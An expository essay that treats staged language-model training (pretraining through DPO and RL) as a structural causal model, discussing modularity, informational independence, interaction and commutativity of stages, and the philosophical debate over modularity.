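# Independent causal mechanisms and staged language model training

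## Staged language model training and structural causal models

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train the model in stages. Each stage has its own data, objective and settings, and turns one checkpoint (the network's saved weights) into a new one. A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations describing how some quantities produce others, where replacing one equation leaves the others unchanged. People who work on language models often treat training stages as if they were such equations. They ask what reinforcement learning "did" to a model, or swap in a new fine-tuning set and expect the rest of the recipe to work as before. Whether this is justified depends on what happens inside the stages and on what exactly an SCM requires.

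### From random weights to a finished model

Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026, *Instella-MoE Technical Report*) released the weights from every major training stage, along with the data mixtures and settings, which makes their model convenient to follow. It has 16 billion weights and uses 2.8 billion of them for each token.

Pretraining starts from random weights and trillions of tokens of web pages, code and mathematics. At each position the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of the token that actually comes next. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that every token counts equally, whatever its quality. The resulting model is good at continuing documents, which is a different task from answering questions.

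Mid-training keeps the training objective but changes the data. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, define it as any phase between pretraining and post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning), usually on more specialised text with some general text still mixed in. The Instella team ran it three times from the same checkpoint, on slightly different mixtures, and averaged the three sets of weights. The averaged model scored 80.9 over twelve benchmarks, against 79.7 for the best single run. The team then trained it on long documents to increase the amount of text it can handle at once from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. This lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 77.1 to 62.8. Further training on maths and code raised the score to 81.5 and completed the base model.

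Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on prompts with example answers. The objective is still log-probability, now of the answer given the prompt, so the model learns to imitate the examples. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that SFT has the usual weakness of imitation. The model trains on other people's text but in use has to continue from its own, where small errors can compound.

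Fitting a reward model does not change the language model. The training data are prompts, pairs of answers, and a record of which answer a person or an AI judge preferred. The result is a function r(x, y) that scores answer y to prompt x. The standard method models the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ as σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where the logistic function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and picks the r that makes the recorded preferences most probable. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change these probabilities, because they depend only on differences between scores.

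Liu and Ranjan's team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of answers without a reward model. Each of their pairs had one answer from a strong model and one from a much weaker model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline with a reward model that reasons in text before it grades. The reward model compares each answer with a fixed answer to the same prompt from another open model, Gemma 4.

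Reinforcement learning (RL) uses prompts without answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. If the scores come from a reward model fitted to human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If a program can check the answer, by running code or comparing a number, developers call the rewards verifiable or checkable. Instella's RL training ran for 1,400 steps, each using 64 prompts with eight answers per prompt. A program graded each answer by the share of the prompt's checkable instructions that it met, and the update weighted the answer by its grade minus the average grade of the eight answers to that prompt.

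The RL training raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 77.1 to 84.1, but lowered the score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 73.2 to 65.2. So the team went back to the DPO checkpoint and trained it to match the RL-trained expert on instruction prompts and the original checkpoint on all other prompts. The resulting model scored 83.7 on IFEval and 73.4 on AIME.

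Wang and colleagues write all these updates in a common form, as the gradient of a token's log-probability times a coefficient, averaged over tokens. The coefficient is 1 in pretraining and SFT, and in RL it depends on the reward. The other big difference is where the text comes from. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by whether the model learns from text supplied from outside, as in SFT, or from text it has just written, as in RL.

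The developer partly decides where one training stage ends and the next begins. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) used RL with checkable rewards first, then a separate stage for software engineering, then RLHF. Its successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, uses one RL stage, in which each answer goes to a checker or a reward model as appropriate, and trains specialists only after that stage.

### The KL-regularised objective

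The textbook RL stage looks for the policy π, meaning the model seen as a rule for choosing answers, that maximises

E over x from D of [ E over y from π of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ].

D is the set of prompts, E is an average, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. π_ref is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the checkpoint that the stage started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they diverge. β is the weight on the KL penalty.

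For β above zero this problem has an exact solution:

π_new(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum over all answers of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), and just makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β log(π_new/π_ref) + β log Z. Put that into the objective, and for each prompt the bracket turns into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_new). The first term does not involve π at all. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best π is π_new. (The per-prompt constant that preference data leave undetermined cancels against Z, so it does no harm.)

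As a hypothetical example, suppose right answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β = 0.5. The formula then multiplies the relative weight of right answers by exp(2), or about 7.4. If the reference policy is right 10% of the time, the new policy is right 45% of the time. If the reference is right 0.1% of the time, the new policy is right only 0.7% of the time, even though the odds of a right answer grow by the same factor. If the reference never gives a right answer, the new policy never does either. So even when RL optimizes its objective exactly, the new policy still depends on the earlier checkpoint, whose probabilities are a factor in the formula.

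Real runs are not perfect in this sense because they stop after some number of steps and a network cannot represent every possible distribution. Many also set β to zero, which removes the KL term. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Olmo 3* so that the policy could move more freely, and report that it caused neither instability nor over-optimisation. Liu and colleagues did the same for Instella. The objective then no longer depends on the reference policy, and all policies that put all their probability on top-scoring answers are equally good. The starting checkpoint still matters because it determines which answers the model tries. In both pipelines, a group of answers with identical scores contributes nothing to the update, so a model that fails every attempt at a problem learns nothing from it.

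### Structural causal models

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a large number of base models. Let B be the strength of a base model, N the number of fine-tuning examples it gets and S its score afterwards, each measured from its average in some convenient unit. Suppose also that the developer gives weaker models more examples. With invented coefficients, an SCM for this might be:

B = U_B

N = −B + U_N

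S = 3B + N + U_S

Each line is a mechanism in which the right-hand side produces the left, so solving the third line for B would give correct algebra but a wrong causal claim. The U's are noise terms for everything the model leaves out, such as budgets, staff and luck. We assume they are independent of each other and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same variance. The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: B → N, B → S and N → S.

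If we observe that a model got one unit more examples than average, we should expect its score to be below average. A large N is evidence of a weak base. With these equations the expected B is −½, so the expected score is 3 × (−½) + 1 = −½.

Setting N to 1, rather than observing that N = 1, means replacing the second equation with N = 1 and leaving the other two unchanged. This is a hard intervention, written do(N = 1) in Judea Pearl's notation. The base models are now no weaker than usual (B averages zero), and the expected score is +1. Someone who had looked only at the records would have concluded that extra examples do harm, when in this causal model they help.

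A soft intervention replaces the mechanism with another mechanism instead of a constant. For instance, the developer might hand out examples without regard to strength, so that N = U_N. A randomised experiment does this, and observing N then gives the same answer as setting it.

The +1 rests on an assumption that is easy to miss. The calculation took the third equation from the old world, where the developer favoured weak models, and used it in a new one. The assumption that it survives the move has the name modularity, or autonomy. It could be false. If getting more examples meant hiring less careful writers, each example would be worth less than before, and the third equation would change along with the second. (Modularity is only one of several things that people mean by "independent" mechanisms; the independence of the noise terms is another.)

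### Training written as an SCM

Liu, Neubig and Xiong write training as a sequence of phases, each with a dataset and an objective, each starting from the parameters that the last one left. Adding the settings and the randomness gives

θ_k = F_k(θ_{k−1}, D_k, h_k, U_k), and Y = g(θ_K).

θ_k is the checkpoint after stage k, and θ_0 is the random starting point. D_k is the data. h_k is the settings, taken broadly enough to include the objective, the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), β and any reward model. U_k is the random seed and whatever else is left to chance. F_k is the training procedure, θ_K the last checkpoint, and Y some behaviour of interest, such as a test score or how often the model refuses a request; g covers the test itself. The answers that a model writes during RL are not part of D_k. F_k produces them as it runs, out of θ_{k−1} and U_k.

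For the model of Liu and colleagues, the pieces look like this:

| k | Stage | D_k | Peak learning rate (part of h_k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pretraining | 7.1 trillion tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | Mid-training | about 100 billion tokens in each of three runs | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | Long-context extension | about 194 billion tokens, then 20 billion | 2 × 10⁻⁴, then 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | SFT | about 2.9 million examples, then 512,000 selected ones | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
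| 5 | DPO | 150,000 pairs of answers | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6 | RL, then matching to teachers | 29,800 prompts, then a mixed set | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The training settings affect the result. Instella sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and a balancing rule spreads the load among them. When this rule was left on during DPO, with a learning rate 5,000 times lower than in pretraining, it changed the first-choice sub-network for 54% of tokens, and DPO made the model less accurate. With the rule off, the first choice changed for only 5% of tokens, and DPO improved the model.

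U_k can also include timing, not just a number in a configuration file. The RL system of Ettinger and colleagues replaces the weights on its answer-generating machines partway through an answer, so the version of the model that writes each token depends on when the replacement happens.

The graph of these equations is a chain from θ_0 to Y, with D_k, h_k and U_k as inputs at each stage. If the graph has no other arrows, early stages can affect behaviour only through the last checkpoint. Real pipelines tend to have extra arrows. In stage 6 of Instella, θ_5 initialises both the expert and the final model, and is also one of the final model's teachers. For the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues had the starting checkpoint attempt each RL prompt eight times and removed the prompts it solved more than 62.5% of the time, so D_k depends on θ_{k−1}.

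A developer can edit the script for one stage without changing the others. If they replace D_4 in SFT and rerun everything after it, DPO and RL start from different checkpoints, which the chain allows for. But we cannot tell from the notation whether F_5 and F_6 still affect the model as they did before, or whether changing one F_k in practice means changing the others too.

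## Five meanings of independence between mechanisms

One thing people mean by independent mechanisms is that the pipeline is modular, so if a developer replaces F_5, the other F's still turn checkpoints into checkpoints by the same rules. They may also mean that one mechanism carries no information about another, or that changes in the world usually affect only a few mechanisms at once. It is also natural to call two training stages independent if their effects add up, or if their order makes no difference. A pipeline can have some of these properties and lack others, so a test for one can be useless for another.

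### From autonomy to independent mechanisms

The idea of modularity is older than the SCM. The economist Ragnar Frisch discussed it under the name "autonomy" in a 1938 memorandum for the League of Nations, later published as *Autonomy of Economic Relations* (2012). In 1944 Trygve Haavelmo explained it with the example of a car. A driver could record the car's top speed on a flat, dry road for each position of the gas pedal and get a very accurate curve to use for driving at a chosen speed. But a change in any working part of the car could make the curve inaccurate. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold, because they describe parts of the car regardless of what happens to the other parts. In Haavelmo's terms, the curve has very little autonomy and the physical laws have a lot.

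Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree, and it depends on which changes are being considered. A relation may hold for years without being autonomous, simply because nothing that would break it has happened. For example, a fine-tuning recipe may have worked on five base models in a row only because the models were similar. Algebra alone cannot identify which of several equivalent sets of equations is the autonomous one, because that requires knowing how the system works.

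In a discussion in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, econometricians distinguish Frisch's notion of autonomy from a related one of Tjalling Koopmans. Frisch calls something autonomous if it stays the same when other things change, while Koopmans calls a relation autonomous if one can move it from one model to another. Developers would like both, so that RL keeps working as before when they revise SFT, and so that they can reuse an SFT stage on somebody else's base model.

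Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, credits Haavelmo with being the first to recognise that economic models can guide policy, and traces the modern causal framework back to that insight. In Pearl's version, autonomy is what entitles the do-operator to keep the equations it does not replace. (The philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that causal systems have to be modular.)

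Bernhard Schölkopf and his collaborators then broadened the idea into the principle of independent causal mechanisms (ICM), according to which a system consists of autonomous modules that neither inform nor influence each other. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From statistical to causal learning*, treat these as two separate requirements. "Influence" is modularity, meaning that changing one mechanism does not change the others. "Information" adds the requirement that knowing some mechanisms tells us nothing about another. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) usefully distinguishes modularity, which is part of what an SCM means, from the ICM principle, which is an additional conjecture about how nature is organised and could be false of a system that an SCM describes perfectly well.

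### Information and sparse changes

The standard example, used in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), is the altitude A and average temperature T of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, so the causal way to factor the joint distribution is P(A) · P(T | A), the distribution of altitudes times the distribution of temperature at each altitude. The altitudes may differ between the two countries, but the physics that makes high places cold is much the same.

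Suppose temperature falls by 6 °C per kilometre of altitude, with random variation around that line of 3 °C (one standard deviation), and that altitudes have a standard deviation of 0.5 km in Austria and 1 km in Switzerland. The rule for predicting temperature from altitude is then the same in both countries, but the rule for predicting altitude from temperature differs. For each extra degree, the best straight-line estimate of altitude falls by 83 metres in Austria and by 133 metres in Switzerland. The standard deviation of temperature also differs, at 4.2 °C in Austria and 6.7 °C in Switzerland. So if we write the joint distribution as P(A) · P(T | A), only P(A) differs between the countries, but if we write it as P(T) · P(A | T), both factors differ.

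Schölkopf and his co-authors generalise this into the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few factors of the causal split. Unlike modularity, this is a claim about which changes tend to happen, so testing it requires a record of many changes. A modular system can violate the hypothesis. If a company revises every training stage for each new model, its changes are not sparse, even if it could have revised each stage alone. Changes can also be sparse in a system that is not modular. If editing the first stage of a ten-stage pipeline always alters the second, but nothing else, then each change affects at most two of the ten stages, but the pipeline is still not modular.

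Informational independence applies even if there is only one country and nothing has ever changed. We can't infer anything about where the Austrians built their stations from the fact that temperature falls by 6 °C per kilometre. In the other direction, knowing either P(T) or P(A | T) helps us describe the other, because the spread of altitudes helps determine both.

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, made this exact. Write each mechanism as a string of bits. Let K(y) be the length of the shortest program that prints the string y, let x* be the shortest program that prints x, and let K(y | x*) be the length of the shortest program that prints y when it has x* as input. The algorithmic mutual information of x and y is

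I(x : y) = K(y) − K(y | x*),

the number of bits that x* saves in describing y. Two mechanisms are informationally independent if this is zero, apart from a constant that does not depend on the strings. For a whole system, Janzing and Schölkopf require that the shortest description of the joint distribution is just the shortest descriptions of the mechanisms, one after another.

They argue for the requirement by imagining a source that produces values of x and a machine that turns each x into a y. P(X) is a property of the source and P(Y | X) is a property of the machine, and neither depends on which x is passing between them. If the two share a lot of information, there must be a further causal link between them, in how somebody designed them.

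In one of Janzing and Schölkopf's examples, a fair coin determines whether a bell curve sits to the left or to the right, and we draw a number from that curve. In the backward model, we first draw a number from a distribution with two humps, then use it to generate heads or tails, with the probability of one outcome rising along an S-shaped curve as the number increases. The position and steepness of the S-shaped curve have to match the humps exactly, or the joint distribution no longer consists of two bell curves. Janzing and Schölkopf reject the backward model because of this match alone, without comparing it with the forward one.

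K is uncomputable, so in practice one has to use a substitute. A long match is also not always informative. Two people who write down the same 1,000 binary digits need not have communicated if the digits are those of π, because a short program can print them. Whether two objects count as independent also depends on background knowledge. Two unrelated people have most of their genetic sequence in common because both are human, so a geneticist looking for a closer relationship has to ask what they share beyond that. Similarly, it is of no interest here that two training stages use the same optimiser and file format.

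Schölkopf and colleagues stress that many variables in a causal graph will depend on each other even if all the mechanisms are independent. For example, the policy after RL depends heavily on the reference policy, which is a factor in its formula, but the data and settings of the RL stage may still carry no information about pretraining. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) shows the corresponding result for single observations. Once we have a variable's direct causes and its own mechanism, the other mechanisms do not help to compress its value any further.

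Informational independence fails most obviously in systems whose parts evolution or a designer has tuned to each other, and a training pipeline has a designer. Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018) note in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* that if independent mechanisms each produce their own dataset, training a separate module on each dataset cannot create a dependence between the modules. Training stages lack this guarantee because they change the same weights one after another, and the people who set up the later stages have usually seen the results of the earlier ones.

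### Adding and doubling

The other two properties are not part of the ICM principle. Two stages have no interaction if the effect of changing one is the same whatever the other is. They commute if they give the same result in either order.

Take a pipeline that works on numbers, in which stage A adds 1 and stage B doubles. As an SCM it is

y = x + 1

z = 2y.

Starting from 3, adding 1 (stage A) and then doubling (stage B) gives 8. Without B the result is 4, without A it is 6, and without either it is 3. A's effect is therefore 1 when B is absent (4 − 3) and 2 when B is present (8 − 6), so the stages interact. They also don't commute, since doubling first and then adding 1 gives 7 instead of 8.

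The pipeline is nevertheless modular. If we replace A with a stage that adds 5, B still doubles, and the result is 16. If we replace B with a stage that triples, A still adds 1, and the result is 12. We can also calculate the 7 from the modular model by replacing the first equation with doubling and the second with adding 1. A has a larger effect when B is present because B still doubles whatever it receives, including the 1 that A added.

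Someone who recorded only the first and last numbers would find that z = 2x + 2. This equation holds for the current pipeline, but like Haavelmo's pedal curve, it stops holding as soon as anyone edits either stage.

To state the same point in calculus, let A add a and let B multiply by b, so that the output is b(x + a). B's rule, "multiply by b", does not contain a, so its derivative with respect to a is zero. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* defines autonomy by a derivative of this kind. Interaction, by contrast, concerns the output and appears in its mixed second derivative with respect to a and b, which is 1 here.

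Modularity and absence of interaction are easy to confuse. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, cite the ICM principle as their reason for making a language model's features more nearly perpendicular. (A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that seems to stand for a concept.) They first describe the aim as intervening on one mechanism without altering the functional form of the others, which is modularity. They also want to manipulate one feature without substantially altering the effects of other features, which is closer to absence of interaction. This second condition requires more than modularity, since adding and doubling meets the first but not the second. It may well be worth having. In one demonstration, they replaced the feature for the name Mike with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model correctly solved the same sum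 about Aquaman.

### The interaction contrast

The usual measure of interaction is the contrast

Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00,

where the first subscript is 1 if the first stage is present and 0 if it is absent, and the second subscript does the same for the second stage. It is the effect of the first stage when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. For adding and doubling it is 8 − 4 − 6 + 3 = 1.

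The table gives the contrast for four modular pipelines, all starting from 3, first for the results themselves and then for their natural logarithms.

| Pipeline | Neither stage | First only | Second only | Both | Contrast | Contrast of logarithms | Both, in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1, then double | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Double, then add 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 0 | −0.13 | 8 |
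| Double, then triple | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Add 1, then add 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | −0.11 | 6 |

Doubling and tripling a number commute but interact. Doubling it and then adding 1 shows no interaction, but the stages don't commute. So neither commutativity nor the absence of interaction implies the other, and a modular pipeline can have both properties, only one, or neither.

Both the size of the contrast and its presence depend on the scale of measurement. Multiplying every result by 10 multiplies the contrast by 10. Taking logarithms removes the interaction in the first and third pipelines and creates one in the second and fourth.

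Test scores have the same problem. In the hypothetical case, RL multiplied the odds of a right answer by exp(2), which took one model from 0.1% to 0.7% and another from 10% to 45%. Suppose the second model started higher because of extra mid-training. In percentage points, the contrast is about 34, a large interaction. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of being right and wrong, RL adds exactly 2 in both cases, so the contrast is zero. Both scales are valid, but a customer probably cares about the percentage, while someone who wants to know what RL does to the policy may learn more from the log-odds.

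Some interactions remain on every scale that preserves the order of the scores. This happens when a stage raises the score without the other stage and lowers it with the other stage, because the two effects have opposite signs on any such scale. But if each stage raises the score both with and without the other, the contrast is zero on some order-preserving scale. A report that two stages "interact" therefore needs to name the scale, and ideally to say whether any effect changed sign.

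### Making independence fail

Suppose now that the person in charge of B looks at A's output before choosing the factor. A turns 3 into 4, so B multiplies by 4, and the pipeline gives 16. With numbers this small, the factor could match A's output by coincidence. Suppose instead that A adds a random thousand-digit number, and the factor is again A's output, which is that number plus 3. Informational independence then fails, because anyone who knows A and the starting value can work out B's factor, which would otherwise take about 3,300 bits to describe.

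Modularity still holds, provided that B's factor stays the same when A changes. In the numerical example, if we replace A with a stage that adds 2, B still multiplies by 4 and the result is 20. If B instead squared its input, it would follow one fixed rule with no number copied from A, and the new result would be 25. The two versions of B agree on the original run, since 4 × 4 is 16 either way, so we can tell them apart only by changing B's input.

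For modularity to fail, B's rule itself has to change when somebody replaces A. Imagine a bug that redraws B's factor at random whenever anyone edits A. The factor was 2. Someone changes A to add 2, the factor becomes 3, and the pipeline gives 15, where the modular model predicted 10. To confirm what happened, we can feed B the same input before and after the edit. An input of 4 used to give 8 and now gives 12. (Informational independence survives here, since the factor is a random draw that has nothing to do with the number A adds.)

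Looking for interactions would be a poor way to catch such a bug. Suppose B doubles the result when A is absent and multiplies it by 1.75 when A is present. If the result is 3 with neither, 4 with A alone, 6 with B alone and 7 with both, the contrast is 7 − 4 − 6 + 3 = 0, so the pipeline shows no interaction even though it is not modular.

So modularity can hold even when training stages interact or their order matters. If RL raises scores more after better mid-training, the RL stage may be the same function as before, applied to a better checkpoint. Evidence against modularity would have to show that replacing the mid-training stage changes what RL does to a given checkpoint.

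## The philosophical dispute over modularity

Some philosophers think that a system must be modular to count as causal. If they are right, and each training stage is a genuine causal mechanism, then replacing mid-training cannot change what RL does to a given checkpoint, and there is no need to test whether it does. Daniel Hausman and James Woodward have defended a view of this kind, and Nancy Cartwright has argued against it, using toasters and car engines as examples. A more technical problem arises when a modular system reaches equilibrium and a model describes only that equilibrium.

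### From manipulation to the Markov condition

In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) start from the idea that we can use causes to manipulate their effects. Roughly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* puts it, if C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way should change E. Hausman and Woodward argue that anyone who accepts this must also accept the causal Markov condition, which states that once we know a variable's direct causes, no other variables except its effects can give us any more information about it.

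The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If X causes Y, some way of changing X is a way of changing Y. If X does not cause Y, changing X on its own makes no difference to Y.
2. To change X on its own, we must be able to replace the mechanism that produces X without disturbing the mechanisms that produce other variables. So distinct mechanisms must be separately changeable, which is modularity.
3. Even when nobody intervenes and the direct causes of X stay fixed, X still varies a little because of influences that the model leaves out. If these influences reach other variables only through X, they work like small natural interventions on X.
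4. So if X does not cause Y, the leftover variation in X tells us nothing about Y, as the Markov condition requires.

Suppose the developer who gives weaker base models more fine-tuning examples also writes longer reports on stronger models. Models with many examples will then tend to have short reports, because both depend on the strength of the base model. Among models with equally strong bases, the number of examples still varies, perhaps because some of the people writing examples were ill. If the examples have no effect on the reports, this remaining variation should not correlate with report length, because nothing would have caused the correlation. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, argue that violations of the condition go against a widely shared expectation that such spontaneous correlations do not occur.

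Step 3 relies on the strong assumption that every variable has some influences of its own, and much of Cartwright's criticism is that many variables have none.

### Toasters, bombs and carburettors

Cartwright (2007), in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two*, a reprint of a 2002 paper, agrees with the 1999 article that an equation is a causal law if it still holds when we intervene on its independent variables, and considers this useful for testing causal hypotheses. The disagreement is over whether every effect in a causal system must be independently manipulable.

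Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, distinguishes two things that this could mean. On one reading, which we can call replaceable laws, there could be another system just like this one except that the laws for one effect have given way to a law that fixes its value. On the other reading, every effect has a cause all its own, which can add to whatever the other causes are doing and so bring the effect to any value in its range. For a linear system, having such causes means that the equations look like this:

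x₁ = u₁

x₂ = a·x₁ + u₂

x₃ = b·x₁ + c·x₂ + u₃

The u's must be independent of each other and able to take any combination of values, and none may be fixed at zero. The SCM for the fine-tuned base models has this form, with U_N as the private cause of the number of examples, N. We can set N to 1 by deleting its equation if laws are replaceable, or by keeping the equation and adjusting U_N if N has a private cause. Cartwright sees no reason to think that the right replacement laws are always possible, but sets that reading aside in this paper and argues against the claim about private causes.

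In her toaster, heat expands a sensor until it touches a plate and completes a circuit. The circuit powers an electromagnet, which pulls back a catch and releases a lever. The lever's movement breaks the circuit and pushes the toast rack open. The lever causes the rack to move, but the two are bolted together, so as long as the toaster is intact, neither can move without the other.

A defender of modularity might answer that the bolt is itself a private cause of the rack's movement, meaning one that acts directly on no other part. Cartwright replies that this confuses the causes at work inside a toaster with the facts that make it a toaster of this design. She also asks where the bolt's probability distribution would come from. Every toaster that meets the design has the bolt, so the bolt does not vary among them. Some toasters from a real factory will lack it, but a factory that leaves out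 bolts may well misplace sensors too, and then the supposedly private causes are not independent.

The doctrine also seems to rule out a bomb that cannot be defused. Such a bomb might have parts that work only in a vacuum, sealed so that nobody could get at one link in the chain without affecting all the others. The doctrine would have to mean either that nobody can build this device or that what happens inside it is not causation. Cartwright reasonably finds both conclusions odd. Unlike a perpetual motion machine, the sealed device doesn't seem to break any known law of physics.

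None of this counts for much against the claim that each law can be replaced separately. We can take out the bolt and move the rack by hand, and we can at least describe a bomb with one link missing. The carburettor is a stronger counterexample. In *Causation*, Cartwright sets out laws that relate the fuel entering the chamber to airflow, airflow to air pressure, and air pressure to the suction of the pistons and the position of the throttle. Each law has a coefficient that depends on the geometry of the chamber. Somebody who wants more acceleration might widen the venturi, the narrow passage that the air flows through, to let more fuel past. But this would also weaken the drop in pressure that sucks the fuel in, so it would probably have the opposite effect. Changing any of the laws means redesigning the carburettor, which changes the others too. Engineers design it this way on purpose,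 because a separate physical part for each causal connection would waste space and material.

Perhaps someone could add a valve that changes only one of the laws, but the result would be a different carburettor, and the two sides disagree about whether we can learn anything about this one from the possibility of a different machine. Cartwright's fairly modest conclusion is that asking what would happen if we changed one cause by intervention is a good question about modular systems, but that many systems aren't modular.

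### The defence, and the gap in the proof

Hausman answers examples like the toaster by arguing that the lever is only part of what makes the rack move. A complete cause also includes helpful conditions and the absence of disturbances, and two effects of the same lever are unlikely to share all of these. For instance, something could jam the rack without affecting the circuit. Cartwright grants that such disturbances are plausible, but points out that a jam breaks the connection between lever and rack altogether. To serve as the rack's private cause, it would have to add to or subtract from the lever's effect in a controlled way. In *Causation* she allows that Hausman may be right about one-off events in the open world, but denies that he is right about machines whose repeatable behaviour depends on a single underlying structure.

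Modularity makes experiments easier, and Cartwright suspects that this is why people believe in it. But experimenters manage without it. For example, giving patients a medicine can affect their recovery both through the drug itself and by making them feel cared for. Researchers give the control group a dummy pill so that the psychological effect is the same in both groups, instead of looking for a way to deliver the drug without that effect. If recovery improves by 5 points with the drug and by 2 with the dummy, the drug accounts for 3. If the drug could be delivered without any psychological effect, the 2 would be 0, but the researchers would still need to know that.

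Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, concede that Cartwright's comments exposed gaps in their argument, and they rebuild it. They also dispute her claim that the Markov condition typically fails when a cause produces by-products at random. In one of her examples, a particle hits an atom, which then emits two new particles. These can fly apart along either of two lines, each with probability ½, and conservation of momentum makes them take the same line. The Markov condition requires the two particles' paths to be independent given the state of the atom, so the chance of finding both on the first line should be ½ × ½ = ¼, but it is actually ½. A fuller description of the atom might remove the discrepancy, but not if the line they take is truly random, as it is on some interpretations of quantum mechanics.

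Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, objects that the proof relies on the claim that any relation which passes a certain kind of test is causal, rather than on the premise that causes can manipulate their effects. This claim corresponds to the second sentence of step 1, since "if X does not cause Y, changing X on its own makes no difference to Y" is equivalent to "if changing X on its own makes a difference to Y, X causes Y". One could accept the premise about manipulation and still doubt this claim. She adds that the proof is invalid anyway, and that the kind of testability Hausman and Woodward want does not require the Markov condition.

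Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, also finds the argument invalid and its conclusion substantially weaker than the Markov condition. Steel traces the invalidity to two features of Hausman and Woodward's definition of modularity, one of which is that it is stated in terms of pairs of variables. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records a third result, heads if the coins differ and tails if they match, then any two of the three results are independent, but any two together determine the third. Checking variables pair by pair can therefore miss a dependence among three of them, whereas the Markov condition covers all of a variable's non-effects together.

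The other feature is that their interventions are "arrow-breaking", meaning they cut a variable off from its usual causes, as do(N = 1) does. The Markov condition describes a system in which those causes are still at work, so we need a further assumption to connect the system's behavior before and after the cut.

Steel thinks that a reformulated definition of modularity would make the argument valid, but doubts that the repaired version gives any substantially new insight into why the Markov condition holds. That seems right to me as a matter of logic: the more independence one builds into the definition, the less there is left to prove. *Is Determinism More Favorable than Indeterminism for the Causal Markov Condition?*

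A 2022 source discusses the known result that a deterministic system satisfies the Markov condition if its noise terms are jointly independent. That assumption is in doubt for some systems, such as the toaster.

### A bathtub at equilibrium

Even if the parts of a system are modular, a model of its settled state may not be. The standard example is a bathtub that Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon described in 1994. Water runs in from a tap and out through an open drain. The level rises until the drain lets out as much as the tap lets in, and then stays constant. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, gives three equations for the settled state:

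O = I

O = K√P

P = gD

I is the inflow, O the outflow through the drain, P the pressure at the drain and D the depth of the water. K is the size of the drain and g the strength of gravity. If I = 6, K = 2 and g = 10 in arbitrary units, the outflow is 6, the pressure 9 and the depth 0.9.

Suppose we want a depth of 0.4 instead. Mooij describes three ways to get it, each of which replaces a different equation.

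| Equation replaced | Physical method | Outflow | Pressure | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leave the tub alone | 6 | 9 | 0.9 |
| O = I | Cut the tub down to 0.4 and let it overflow | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| O = K√P | Disable the drain and send the inflow straight to the outflow once the water reaches 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| P = gD | Seal the tub at 0.4 and keep it completely full | 6 | 9 | 0.4 |

So do(D = 0.4) is ambiguous here. Mooij proposes specifying both the variable being set and the equation being replaced. An SCM cannot represent this extra information because it assigns exactly one equation to each variable. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) likewise concludes that listing only the equilibrium equations loses information about interventions.

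The system loses its modularity as the water settles. Before that, the depth D changes at a rate proportional to inflow minus outflow (I − O), the pressure P moves towards gD, and the outflow O moves towards K√P. Each rule governs one variable, and we can override one and keep the others, so the dynamics are modular. Once the depth is steady, the rule for depth reduces to O = I, which does not include depth.

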